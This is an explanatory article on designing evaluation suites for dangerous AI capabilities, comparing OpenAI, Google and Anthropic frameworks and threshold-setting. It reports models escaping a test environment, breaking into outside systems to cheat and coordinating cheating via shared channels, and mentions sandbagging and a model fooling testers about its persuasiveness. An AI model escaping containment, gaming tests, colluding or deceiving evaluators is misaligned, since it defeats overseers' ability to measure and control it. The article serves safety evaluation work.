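# Designing evaluation suites for dangerous AI capabilities

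## What an evaluation suite for dangerous capabilities is

A dangerous-capability evaluation suite is a set of tests of whether an AI model can do things that would help someone cause severe harm. The tests usually cover biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Developers run these suites on their own models, and governments and specialist firms also run them. The results inform decisions about whether to release a model, what protections to put around it and how closely to guard its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, says that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have all published policies that tie what they do next to this kind of testing.

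### The basic terms

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, made of one or more scored tasks. One example is a set of questions about why a virology experiment went wrong, scored against the answers of trained virologists. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) uses "evaluation suite" for a collection of evaluations that together help with one specific decision about risk. By this definition, fifty hacking puzzles are not a suite until someone has specified which decision their scores will inform.

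Many cybersecurity evaluations are capture-the-flag (CTF) exercises. The tester hides a short piece of text, the flag, in a computer system, and the model has to find a way in and retrieve it. The format comes from hacking competitions for people, and it suits automated testing because a program can check the flag.

A threat model describes who or what could cause harm with a model's help, and how. In one example from Gekker and colleagues, developers with no security background use AI to build automated attack tools, which gives many more people access to high-end tools. A risk scenario makes the threat model concrete by specifying details such as a target, an actor and a time frame. For example, a talented developer uses a language model to write advanced ransomware quickly, then sells it to several criminals.

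Most threat models include a bottleneck, something that currently holds the attacker back. For a novice who wants to make a pathogen, it may be hands-on laboratory skill. If a model can supply part of that skill, it gives the novice uplift, an improvement in performance over a stated baseline. To measure uplift, researchers give one group of novices the model and another group only ordinary online resources, then compare how often each group succeeds at the same safe stand-in task. The baseline matters because search engines help people too.

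A capability threshold is the written level of a capability at which a developer considers the risk serious enough to need stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) set one threshold at the point where a model helps anyone with basic training, such as an introductory undergraduate biology course, to create a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threat. Tests don't measure such a description directly, so somebody has to choose a pass mark, the score on a particular evaluation that counts as a sign that the model may have reached the threshold. The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) set a pass mark of 50% aggregate success on a list of tasks meant to show early signs that a model could copy itself and keep itself running without human help. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the UK's AI Security Institute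 (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, says it aims to have a set of evaluations for each threshold it adopts, with agreement in advance on which results count as above the threshold.

Scores also depend on how hard the tester works to bring out the most a model can do. This effort, called elicitation, can involve better prompts, extra training on the subject, or software that lets the model run commands and correct its own mistakes. In *Dangerous Capability Evals*, a talk on Google DeepMind's testing, Phuong (2024) reported that a few weeks of elicitation had improved results by roughly 30%.

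### What a model can do and what its safeguards let through

Dangerous-capability suites aim to measure what a model can do, which can differ a great deal from the behaviour an ordinary user sees. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests and add filters that catch what the training misses, so a model that declines to answer a question about pathogens may still be able to answer it.

The main reason is that safeguards can be removed. Anthropic judged in 2023 that anyone with a model's weights, such as a thief, could almost certainly train away its refusals for less than 1% of the model's training cost. The company therefore defined its danger level by the model's underlying knowledge and abilities, regardless of what its safety features blocked. An attacker may not need the weights. The Frontier Model Forum points out that people with few resources can get past refusals with jailbreaks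 (prompts that trick a model into complying) or a little extra training. Some developers therefore keep low-refusal versions of their models purely for testing.

Refusals also distort the measurement. If a model declines half the questions on a biology test and the marker counts each refusal as a wrong answer, the score understates the model's knowledge, and the developer underestimates how much protection the model needs.

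Testing the safeguarded model still matters, because a capability score alone overstates the danger of a model with good protections, and release decisions have to account for those protections. In 2023, OpenAI planned to run the same evaluations twice, once on versions tuned to be as dangerous as its testers could make them and once with the mitigations in place. It would use the first results to guide security and the building of safeguards, and the second to assess the remaining risk. AISI also treats the strength of safeguards as a separate area of testing.

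Propensity, as distinct from capability, is whether a model would use its abilities to cause harm without anyone asking it to. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) assigned this question to "alignment evaluations". They expected these to be harder to build than capability evaluations, because a model that behaves well in a test may not do so when it has a real opportunity to cause harm. Their rule of thumb for capability results was to treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming it was misused or misaligned.

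### How the practice began

Shevlane and colleagues from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and research groups published that proposal in May 2023. They were concerned with harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, and observed that very few existing tests addressed harm that large. They listed nine capabilities worth testing, including cyber-offence, deception, weapons acquisition and self-proliferation (a model's ability to escape its environment, earn money and run copies of itself). ARC Evals, a research team now called METR, had already tested GPT-4 and Claude for self-proliferation before their wider release, and OpenAI had examined whether GPT-4 could help with hacking or buy certain chemicals.

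Company policies followed within months. In September, METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) proposed that a developer state in advance how much capability its present protections can handle, test for signs that a model has exceeded that level, and stop if the protections fall behind. METR acknowledged that the plan depended on tests nobody yet knew how to make, which would have to catch early warning signs without constant false alarms. Anthropic's policy took effect the same month, and Anthropic describes itself as the first major AI company to publish one. OpenAI released a beta framework in December with four risk categories and four levels in each. OpenAI's later *Preparedness Framework* reduces the categories to three.

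The first published results were modest. The *Gemini* (2023) report described Google's models solving entry-level capture-the-flag challenges but struggling with any that needed longer exploration and planning. In 2024 Google DeepMind piloted a broader suite, which Phuong acknowledged did not yet contain tests as hard as the thresholds. AISI, originally named the AI Safety Institute, spent its first year building its own evaluations and trying them on models from the major companies.

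*UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reported in December 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the hardest cyber range AISI had ever built. A cyber range is a mock computer network for practising attacks. Three years earlier, the leading models stalled on puzzles written for students and hobbyists.

### From a decision to a test

Gekker and colleagues argue that designers should start from the decision the results will serve and the people who will read them, rather than collecting and running whatever hard tests exist. Designers then write down the threat models and risk scenarios that bear on that decision. From those they pick out the critical capabilities, which are the specific and measurable skills that would make the most difference to an attacker, and set the level at which each becomes dangerous. They write the evaluations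 only after these steps.

Gekker and colleagues use this order because experts will disagree about where a threshold belongs, and the disagreement does little harm during design. It does far more once the scores have arrived and a release date is approaching. Irregular's *Best Practices for Evaluations and Evaluation Suites*, an earlier and plainer account of the same steps, similarly recommends that the designer settle beforehand how a capability might cause harm, because that link is always complicated. People reading the results then only have to judge whether the model has the capability.

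Irregular, a firm that sells evaluations, produced both documents. It was called Pattern Labs when the 2025 paper came out. Its *Introducing Frontier AI Security* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK government among the organisations it has worked with and mentions millions of dollars in annual revenue. The firm therefore has practical experience with evaluations, but it also gains if others adopt its approach. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, reported that models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had breached outside systems during tests the firm ran. That report bears much more on how safely Irregular contained its tests than on whether the design sequence is sound.

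The evidence for this sequence is professional experience. Gekker and colleagues present guidelines drawn from practice and say that experimental validation would be valuable future work. AISI and the Frontier Model Forum both describe moving from pathways of harm to evaluations in much the same way. This is some support, though the UK government and leading AI developers are also Irregular's partners and customers.

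### A worked example: insiders in critical infrastructure

The paper follows one imaginary case through every step. An authority has to decide whether to allow an AI system to be deployed. It worries that the system could enable software developers with no security expertise to attack critical infrastructure, such as power or water networks. As it stands, the worry is far too broad to test, because it covers any developer, any target and any method, at any time.

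The first assumptions concern the decision. Experts will study the results and then decide, so the suite does not have to produce an automatic yes or no. The authority cares only about the coming year and its own jurisdiction, so the suite can leave out attacks that would require the tools of five years from now and attacks on facilities across the border. For example, it does not need a nuclear scenario if the state has no nuclear plants.

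The authority next defines the threat, keeping all types of infrastructure in scope but limiting the attackers to insiders, meaning developers who already work at these sites. This excludes foreign hackers, criminal gangs and developers who have never seen the plant.

This choice strongly affects the third step, identifying the critical capability. An employed developer can already program and knows the basics of the infrastructure, so a model that helps with either adds little. Reconnaissance from outside, which means gathering facts about a target, is not critical either, because the insider knows the organization and would probably act from within its network. But an insider without security training lacks the ability to carry out the attack. The paper settles on lateral movement, which means getting from one machine inside a network to more important ones while keeping the ability to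 run malicious code.

The last step is to set the threshold. Malicious code that ordinary security products would detect and stop before it did any harm is unlikely to damage a monitored network, so the ability to write such code falls below the threshold. Gekker and colleagues first suggest that a system reaches the threshold if it can produce code that moves laterally from inside the network with a high probability of escaping standard security products. They then suggest a numerical version, which the system reaches if, 10% of the time, it generates code that enables lateral movement and causes damage, for instance by wiping the server it runs on. Testers can run that code against the security products that meet the state's certification rules for critical infrastructure and that operators use now or will install within the year.

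The vague worry is now something a laboratory could measure, and because the threshold is already expressed as a score, it needs little change to become a pass mark. The 10% figure is a working assumption that the paper does not derive. If each attempt independently had a 10% chance of success, an insider who made ten attempts would have about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, since the first one that sets off an alarm may also be the last. How dangerous a 10% success rate is therefore depends on how many attempts the insider gets, which depends on the network and its guards as much as on the model.

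Each assumption makes the suite cheaper and its result easier to interpret, but also limits what the result covers. A model that fails every test in this suite might still be very useful to an outside attacker. Shevlane and colleagues instead ask that a portfolio of evaluations cover as many plausible threat models as possible, and they name threats that nobody has thought of as a basic limit of the approach. Gekker and colleagues accept that a complete list of threats is often out of reach, so they begin with a few and revise both the list and the suite as they go. Their approach seems more workable for a single authority with a single decision to make, provided that anyone who reports the verdict also reports the assumptions, and that somebody reviews those assumptions at the end of the year.

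### Tests near the threshold and tests below it

Suppose the authority runs its suite and the model never gets its code past the certified security products. That result supports allowing deployment now, but it is almost useless for planning, because the score would be zero whether the model was one version away from success or ten.

This is why Gekker and colleagues want evaluations at the critical level and also within some margin of it. Tests near the threshold help determine whether a model has reached it. Scores on easier tests, which current models pass some of the time, change from one model to the next and show how fast models are approaching the threshold. Shevlane and colleagues made the same recommendation in 2023, calling it a wide difficulty spectrum. Developers need the warning because strong safeguards take time to build. In its beta framework, OpenAI gave that reason for forecasting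 risks as well as measuring them, citing security hardening as an example of work that cannot wait until a model is already dangerous.

An evaluation suite can show that a model's dangerous capabilities have grown even when the model has not reached a danger threshold. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro reached none of Google's Critical Capability Levels, the company's name for thresholds tied to severe harm, but that its cyber abilities had risen markedly over earlier Gemini models. Google responded by testing more often and speeding up its work on safeguards. It would have had no reason to do either if the results had shown only that the model reached no threshold.

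Easy tests can also save effort. Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed evaluators to start with a simple multiple-choice test and run a more thorough evaluation only if the model did well, on the reasonable assumption that a model that fails the easy test will also fail the hard one. But a high score on easy tasks doesn't establish whether the model can do what the threshold describes. In 2024, Phuong saw this weakness in Google DeepMind's suite, which could track rapid progress but lacked tests hard enough to convince anyone that it was time to act.

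## Choosing which capabilities to test

Most threat models involve more skills than anyone has the resources to test. For example, attacking a company's network requires planning, writing code, finding a way in, reaching the important machines and staying hidden, and a model could help with any of these. Gekker and colleagues therefore ask designers to pick a few critical capabilities.

A capability is usually worth testing if it removes a bottleneck, handles the hardest parts of the work, or lets an attacker operate on a much larger scale. What counts as a bottleneck depends on the attacker. Moving between machines stops the untrained insider in the critical-infrastructure example, but is routine for a professional hacker. The hardest parts of the work stop almost everyone. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, describes developing novel biological weapons as work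 that would normally require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. Scale matters even when the attacker can already do everything by hand, because a criminal who breaks into one company a month does much less damage than one whose software breaks into fifty.

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, similarly calls a capability dangerous when it materially weakens a constraint an actor now faces on a credible path to harm. The guide compares the actor's resources to rungs already on a ladder. A model adds rungs, and the danger depends on how many are still missing. For example, a model that writes excellent propaganda or explains uranium enrichment does little for someone who lacks the audience or centrifuges to use its help.

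### OpenAI's five criteria

This kind of ranking works within a threat that somebody has already decided to take seriously. The developer of a general-purpose model also has to choose among threats. In April 2025 OpenAI published five criteria for doing so, which it based partly on a framework from Meta:

- Plausible: there is an identifiable causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt evaluations that closely track the potential for that harm.
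- Severe: a plausible threat model leads to death or grave injury for thousands of people, or to hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
- Net new: nobody could achieve the outcome at that scale, at that cost or with that type of attacker using the tools of 2021 and no frontier AI.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm immediately, or it becomes inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

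A capability that meets all five criteria becomes a Tracked Category. OpenAI measures it for every release the framework covers and prepares safeguards for when a model crosses a threshold. Three areas qualified in 2025: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research.

Capabilities that don't meet OpenAI's criteria for tracking but could still contribute to severe harm become Research Categories. OpenAI promises to develop threat models and better measurements for these, but sets no High or Critical threshold. Some are included because nobody can yet measure them rigorously. Others do no direct harm but could defeat safeguards against other harms. One example is sandbagging, where a model performs differently in a test than it would in real use.

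Self-improvement and long-range autonomy had both belonged to an older category, Model Autonomy. OpenAI tracked self-improvement because it saw a distinct danger that AI capabilities could accelerate quickly, in a way that is hard to follow and perhaps impossible to reverse. Long-range autonomy means carrying out a long sequence of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction. OpenAI made it a Research Category because it considered the threat models for it not yet mature enough.

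Nuclear and radiological weapons also became a Research Category. OpenAI reasoned that a bomb-maker needs fissile material, special equipment and classified expertise, so nobody can fully study the problem outside a classified setting. This explanation best fits a failure on measurability, since severity can hardly have been the obstacle for nuclear weapons. The physical barriers also make the path to harm less plausible for most people.

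The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, accepted the nuclear decision as reasonable prioritisation but objected strongly to the autonomy decision. In thezvi's view, autonomy was advancing quickly and models were already nearly able to replicate themselves, so OpenAI needed to track both at the top level.

A later incident gives this objection some weight. In July 2026, as CSIS recounts, OpenAI disclosed that models taking an internal cybersecurity test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, where they obtained information that helped them cheat. Nobody had directed them to do this, and it took a long chain of actions, which is close to what OpenAI had meant by long-range autonomy. Still, a different category might not have prevented the break-in, since OpenAI already tracked cybersecurity and the models escaped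 during a test of it.

The list may soon change. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) said the company needed an approach that extended beyond the current framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a rewrite was under way.

### The dispute over persuasion

OpenAI planned from the beginning to track persuasion as a risk, naming it in October 2023 along with cybersecurity, chemical and biological threats, and autonomy. The beta framework set the Critical level for persuasion at content that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their natural interest. The 2025 revision dropped persuasion and did not make it a Research Category.

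OpenAI said that the framework covers only harms that meet its definition of severe, and that persuasion did not fit the criteria. It also argued that many of the problems need solutions across society, such as technical standards and laws that help people establish where content came from. In the meantime, it said it would prohibit political manipulation with its products, investigate influence operations among its users and keep studying persuasion outside the framework.

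OpenAI did not specify which of the five criteria persuasion failed, and outsiders have given different answers. In *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025), an anonymous AI safety researcher defended the decision, partly because persuasion is difficult to evaluate before release. The researcher also considered persuasion a more amorphous and ambivalent risk than weapons or cyberattacks. As an example of this ambivalence, Goldman and Kahn cite research from Cornell and MIT which found that conversations with chatbots could lead people to question conspiracy theories.

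By contrast, thezvi thought the only technical ground for excluding persuasion was the requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable. The blogger accepted that a framework for catastrophes can reasonably leave out harms that people can correct as they go. But persuasion might keep people from correcting them. A sufficiently persuasive model could even convince its testers that it was not persuasive, and if a model convinces people that nothing is wrong, they will not try to stop it, even though in theory they still could.

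Other critics questioned the criteria or OpenAI's motive. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at several policy institutes, told Goldman and Kahn that persuasion could be extremely dangerous to particular groups, such as children or people living under authoritarian governments. This is an objection to the severity criterion, which measures harm in deaths, grave injuries and dollars. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, wondered whether OpenAI was putting revenue first. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology warned that it would be a troubling trend if companies gave a risk lower priority just as their systems came close to posing it.

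The timing gives Bogen's concern some support. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reports that recent OpenAI models had already reached "medium" on persuasion, and that under the old rules the company would not release anything rated higher. But the timing doesn't prove a motive, and the same revision kept biology and cybersecurity, where OpenAI also expected its models to become dangerous soon and where strong safeguards would be a heavy burden on the company.

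The argument about disabled correction seems the most serious of these objections, although it concerns a model far more persuasive than any OpenAI had in 2025. It was therefore a weak argument for making persuasion a Tracked Category at the time, but a good one for making it a Research Category, which is meant for capabilities that might cause severe harm later. OpenAI's stated reasons do not explain why it also left persuasion off that list.

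OpenAI returned to the subject a year later in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet Californian and European legal requirements. The framework covers harmful manipulation alongside cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. It also sets a much lower threshold for severity, a material contribution to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. It defines tiers of capability that a tester can compare a model against for every area except manipulation, where OpenAI still prefers to monitor use after release. In its May 2026 announcement of the document, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

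### How Google and Anthropic choose

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), by contrast, gives harmful manipulation its own Critical Capability Level. Google generally defines these levels by analysing the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm, then identifying the minimal set of capabilities the model must have to do so.

If a path to harm requires three capabilities and a model has only two, the model cannot complete it alone, however well it does on those two. Evaluators can then concentrate on the missing one. This reasoning is weaker for misuse, because the attacker may supply the third capability, and it does not cover paths that nobody foresaw.

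Google acknowledges that research on manipulation as a severe risk is at an early stage, and it labels the level exploratory. It also accepts part of the case for leaving manipulation out, since it expects the harm to develop relatively slowly and thinks society could defend itself. For these reasons, Google considers the most expensive security measures excessive, but it keeps the category. The two companies therefore disagree mainly about how to handle a risk they can't yet measure well, and less about the nature of the risk. Google's choice looks safer if manipulation turns out to be serious, because the company has to keep working on tests for it. However, a score against such a tentative level would be hard to interpret.

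Anthropic uses a different list. The July 2026 version of its policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, one for known weapons and one for novel ones. It has another for misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, where a model with enough autonomy and access could carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. That threshold depends on how people use a model as well as on what the model can do, so a capability score alone cannot show whether a model has reached it.

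Anthropic's remaining threshold concerns the automation of research in fields where fast progress could threaten international security or upset the balance of power. Its examples are energy, robotics, weapons development and AI, but for now it evaluates only AI research. It gives three reasons. AI research probably suits the strengths of current models, it is easier to assess than the other fields, and automating it could improve AI so quickly that all the other threats on the list would soon follow. Without the third reason, Anthropic could be accused of testing whatever was easiest to test.

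| Area | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google, April 2026 | Anthropic, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked Category | Critical and Tracked Capability Levels | Two thresholds |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Research Category | Shares the levels for biology and chemistry | No separate threshold |
| Cyberattacks | Tracked Category | Critical Capability Level | No separate threshold |
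| Automated AI research | Tracked Category | Two Critical Capability Levels | Part of a wider threshold on research |
| Manipulation | Outside the framework | Exploratory Critical Capability Level | No separate threshold |
| Autonomy and evasion of oversight | Research Categories | Tracked Capability Level for stealth and situational awareness | Threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings |

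Anthropic may still address risks that are missing from its column. Its policy requires its regular risk reports to cover at least the listed threats, so they can include others. The three developers have similar models and similar fears, but their lists agree fully only on biological and chemical weapons and on AI research. A designer who copies one of these lists also adopts that company's judgement about which risks are ready for testing.

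### One capability or several

After choosing an area, designers have to decide how finely to divide it. Gekker and colleagues give the example of vulnerability research, the systematic search for security weaknesses in computer systems. Designers could treat it as a single capability or as several, one for each type of weakness. Gekker and colleagues recommend whichever definition makes evaluation efficient and fits the decision the results will inform.

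How finely a suite divides capabilities greatly affects the number of tasks it needs. Suppose there are ten types of weakness a model could find, and a usable score takes twenty tasks. Treating each type as a separate capability requires two hundred tasks and ten pass marks that experts have to agree on. Treating them all as one capability might take only twenty tasks, two of each type. But a model that solved both tasks of one type and failed all the others would score 10%, which looks weak, even though it might be excellent at finding that type of weakness, and an attacker often needs only one. Two tasks per type are also too few to distinguish skill from luck.

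Designers can also test the discovery of a flaw separately from its exploitation, though this is difficult. In one test that Gekker and colleagues describe, the model receives code containing a flaw and has to use the flaw to obtain hidden information. The model may remember the flaw from its training data or, if it has internet access, look it up. In either case, the test measures how well the model exploits a known flaw and provides little evidence of whether it can discover one. Cutting off internet access prevents the model from looking up the flaw but also removes a resource that real attackers have.

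OpenAI's highest cyber threshold, Critical, combines finding flaws with exploiting them. In *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, OpenAI designated Astra as its first model with Critical cyber capability. It had concluded that Astra, if given suitable tools and access, could discover unknown flaws in many strongly defended systems and work out how to exploit them without needing step-by-step human direction. A combined threshold matches an attacker's goal of producing a working attack. But when a model fails, evaluators can't tell from the overall result whether it came close to succeeding at one of the stages.

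OpenAI's 2025 framework merges some capability categories and splits others. It puts biological and chemical weapons in one category and uses biological evaluations as the indicator for both, because OpenAI considers the biological threat potentially more severe. This avoids a separate set of chemical tests but could miss a model that is unusually good at chemistry. The framework also splits Model Autonomy into three categories, partly because the evaluations for self-improvement differ from those for the other two, so a single autonomy score would have combined results from quite different tests.

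### Misidentified bottlenecks

Choosing which capabilities to test depends on a claim about what currently stops people from causing harm, and that claim can be wrong. If a suite tests a skill whose absence was never the real obstacle, a high score will cause needless alarm. A low score is worse, because it may reassure people about a model that removes the real obstacle, which the suite didn't test.

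The most important open disagreement of this kind is in biology. OpenAI includes both expert knowledge and help with laboratory work in its definition of the danger. Its tests measure whether a model can supply critical information at each of five stages, from the first idea to release, including how to troubleshoot laboratory procedures. This approach assumes that knowledge, including the kind that advisers can put into words, is a large part of what novices lack.

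CSIS puts more weight on physical obstacles: materials, access to a laboratory, repeated testing and tacit technique, the hands-on skill that people learn by practice and struggle to write down. It cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But it also cites a laboratory trial with 153 participants, in which models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether people completed a multi-stage task.

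The simplest explanation is that models had greatly improved the written plan, while hands-on work remained the bottleneck. The evidence for this is limited. The trial's result was not statistically significant, so it is compatible with a modest benefit as well as with none, and the models tested are now more than a year old. The two experiments also measured different tasks, so the difference between their results does not directly measure how much hands-on skill matters.

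Much of the disagreement also depends on who the attacker is. For novel weapons, Anthropic imagines a team with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from leading programmes. Such a team can already work in a laboratory, and Anthropic considers scarce expertise its main barrier. CSIS also accepts that AI may strengthen well-equipped laboratories and skilled insiders. It cites a 2026 experiment in which researchers used AI to design genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, then made and tested nearly 300 of them and found 16 that worked. The researchers needed specially adapted models, DNA synthesis and extensive screening, which are available to a professional laboratory but not to a novice.

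A suite that assesses the threat from novices needs some evidence about physical work, since written tests alone could badly overstate the danger. For an expert team, a trial with beginners could understate the danger, because their failure in the lab is almost no evidence about whether a model could replace a specialist the team cannot hire.

The same problem affects nuclear weapons. The physical barriers that OpenAI describes are enough to stop a private individual. But CSIS cites David Allison and Stephen Herzog, who argue that AI could lower the knowledge barriers for states that already have scientists, industry and civilian reactors. For those states, the main obstacle may be knowledge.

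### Dangers that fall outside the tests

Developers exclude some dangers because they are hard to measure. Requiring measurability is sensible in one respect, since a threshold that nobody can test will not trigger any safeguards. But how easy a danger is to measure has no bearing on how much harm it could do, and the nuclear decision is a clear example. thezvi argues more broadly that a developer who defends only against threats it can describe in detail will be unprepared for the others. The 2023 framework treated unknown threats as a separate concern. Under the 2025 version, the list is revised once someone has identified a new threat, which may be too late if the first sign is an incident.

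Designers can also miss a danger by testing models one at a time. Suppose an attacker needs help with two steps of an attack, and one company's model can help with only the first step while another company's model can help with only the second. The attacker can complete the attack by using both models, even though each company may truthfully report that its own model does not enable it.

A suite's baseline affects which risks it can detect. OpenAI compares a model's help to novices with the tools of 2021, and Google's baseline for misuse is a world without generative AI. Fixed baselines like these help developers notice when the total danger is growing. If they compared each model only with the one before, every release might look like a small, acceptable step. But a fixed baseline leaves out other current models that an attacker could combine with the one under test. CSIS instead asks how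 much risk a model adds to the tools an actor already has, which now include other models.

Models can also combine their efforts without an attacker. According to a timeline of the Hugging Face incident cited by CSIS, models in training were mistakenly given impossible tasks and used shared infrastructure to coordinate ways of cheating. OpenAI fixed the immediate weaknesses and resumed training, but within days the agents had rebuilt their communication channel, which they later used during the break-in. It is unclear whether one agent could have done the same alone, but a test that gives a single model a single task would not have revealed the coordination.

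## Setting the threshold

After choosing a capability, designers have to decide what level of it is dangerous, because almost every current model can write some malicious code and explain some virology. The suite's tasks and pass marks depend on that threshold.

### What makes a threshold usable

Gekker and colleagues say a threshold should be convenient to measure, follow from the threat model, and be easy for experts to resolve, meaning that they can look at the evidence and agree on whether a model has reached it.

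It is hard to set a threshold that is easy to measure, clear enough that experts can agree whether a model has crossed it, and tied to real harm. "The model answers 80% of the questions on a virology test" meets the first two criteria, but answering test questions doesn't itself cause harm. "The model makes a biological attack that kills thousands substantially more likely" describes what people worry about, but no test measures it, and experts would disagree about both the likelihood and the meaning of "substantially".

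The threshold in the critical-infrastructure example falls between these. Testers can check in a laboratory whether the model's code gets past the certified security products 10% of the time, and they choose those products based on the threat model.

A threshold can also follow from the threat model and be measurable, yet leave it unclear whether a model has crossed it. Two experts might accept the same threat model and the same test but disagree about how much help is "significant". They will agree about models that score very low or very high, so the disagreement only appears when a model scores in the middle, which is when the developer most needs an answer.

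### Two ways to find the level

A designer can start from a level of risk that is unacceptable and work backwards to the capability that would produce it. Suppose a government will tolerate at most ten additional expected deaths a year from one type of attack. It believes that five groups attempt the attack each year and that a successful attack would kill 10,000 people. The additional expected deaths are the number of attempts, times the increase in each attempt's chance of success, times the deaths per success:

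5 × increase × 10,000 = 10

The largest tolerable increase is therefore 0.0002, or one extra success in every 5,000 attempts. No trial with a few hundred volunteers could detect an increase that small. The limit also depends heavily on guesses. If fifty groups attempt the attack each year instead of five, the tolerable increase is ten times smaller, and the government may have no reliable way to find out which number is right.

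The other method starts from what attackers can already do and sets the threshold where a model would take them clearly beyond it. The insider can already program but can't get malicious code past the security products, so the threshold is the point where a model would let them do that. This method doesn't require an estimate of how many attackers exist, but it doesn't establish that the extra ability is unacceptable. A model might help novices a great deal with something that rarely leads to harm, or only slightly with something that could lead to a catastrophe.

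*Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares capability thresholds with risk thresholds, which state directly how much risk is too much. For example, a risk threshold might limit how much a system can raise the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a given amount of economic damage. Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled but harder to evaluate reliably, so they recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. They would give risk thresholds a more direct role if risk estimates become more reliable. They also regard regulators as the most legitimate bodies to set risk thresholds.

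This seems a sensible use of poor estimates, since the company needs them only when it sets the threshold, not for every model. But any error in the estimates carries over into the capability threshold, where it is much harder to see. The approach works best if the company also publishes the risk figure so others can check it.

OpenAI's framework specifies how much harm counts as severe, but not what probability of such harm the company would accept. Under its later governance framework, OpenAI estimates both the severity and the probability of harm from cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. But its published tiers describe only capabilities, so readers can't tell what level of risk each tier represents.

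### Thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks

Google's current wording comes from version 3.1 of its framework, published in April 2026, and Anthropic's from version 3.4, which took effect in July. OpenAI's dates from April 2025, although Axios reports that most of the document goes back to 2023. The rewrite that OpenAI announced in August had not replaced its two thresholds by November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's safety report on its newest models, which still applies High and Critical. (Mowshowitz is the blogger who also posts as thezvi.)

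| Threshold | Whom the model helps | What the model makes possible | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI High, biology and chemistry | Anyone with a basic technical background | Creating a known threat | Tools of 2021 |
| OpenAI Critical, biology and chemistry | An expert, or nobody if the model works alone | A highly dangerous new threat, or a full production cycle without human intervention | None stated |
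| Google Critical Capability Level, chemical to nuclear weapons | Actors with low to medium resources | Additional expected harm on a severe scale | No generative AI |
| Anthropic, known weapons | People with, for example, an undergraduate science degree | Making or obtaining a potentially catastrophic weapon and deploying it | None stated |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | A well-funded team | Designing and deploying a weapon that could do as much harm as COVID-19 | Best AI models of 2023 |
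| OpenAI High, cyber | Not specified | Automated attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automated discovery and use of valuable flaws | Existing bottlenecks |
| OpenAI Critical, cyber | Nobody, or someone who supplies only a broad goal | Working attacks on unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or entirely new attack strategies | None stated |
| Google Critical Capability Level, cyber | Not specified | High-impact attacks that add expected harm on a severe scale | No generative AI |

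OpenAI's High threshold for biology follows closely from its threat model. It specifies the attacker, the outcome and the baseline, so researchers can turn it into an uplift trial. Deciding whether a model has crossed the threshold is harder, because the help has to be "meaningful" and the framework does not define that word with a number.

OpenAI's governance framework gives examples for each tier, but some are very similar. In Tier 1, which is below the danger level, a model can troubleshoot common failures without prompting and give step-by-step guidance with specific parameters. In Tier 2, which has the same definition as High, its help resembles a conversation with an expert and leads to successful troubleshooting. Two careful experts could watch a model diagnose the same failed experiment and place it in different tiers.

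Anthropic's threshold for known weapons is closer to the harm than OpenAI's because it covers deploying the weapon as well as making it, which also gives evaluators more to measure. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons describes the attacker in unusual detail, and the company revised it in May 2026 to match the threat model more closely. But that threshold depends on whether a model can replace a world-leading specialist, and very few people can provide a reference score for such a test or judge whether the model's work is as good as theirs.

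Google's thresholds are capability thresholds in form, but they are close to risk thresholds. To estimate the additional expected harm, an evaluator needs to know how much the model helps people, how many would use its help, and how much damage they would do. For weapons, Google makes this easier by measuring uplift in "reference scenarios", which can specify the attacker and the task. The cyber level doesn't mention scenarios. It requires enough uplift to cause additional severe harm, which is the right concern but gives evaluators almost nothing to build a test from.

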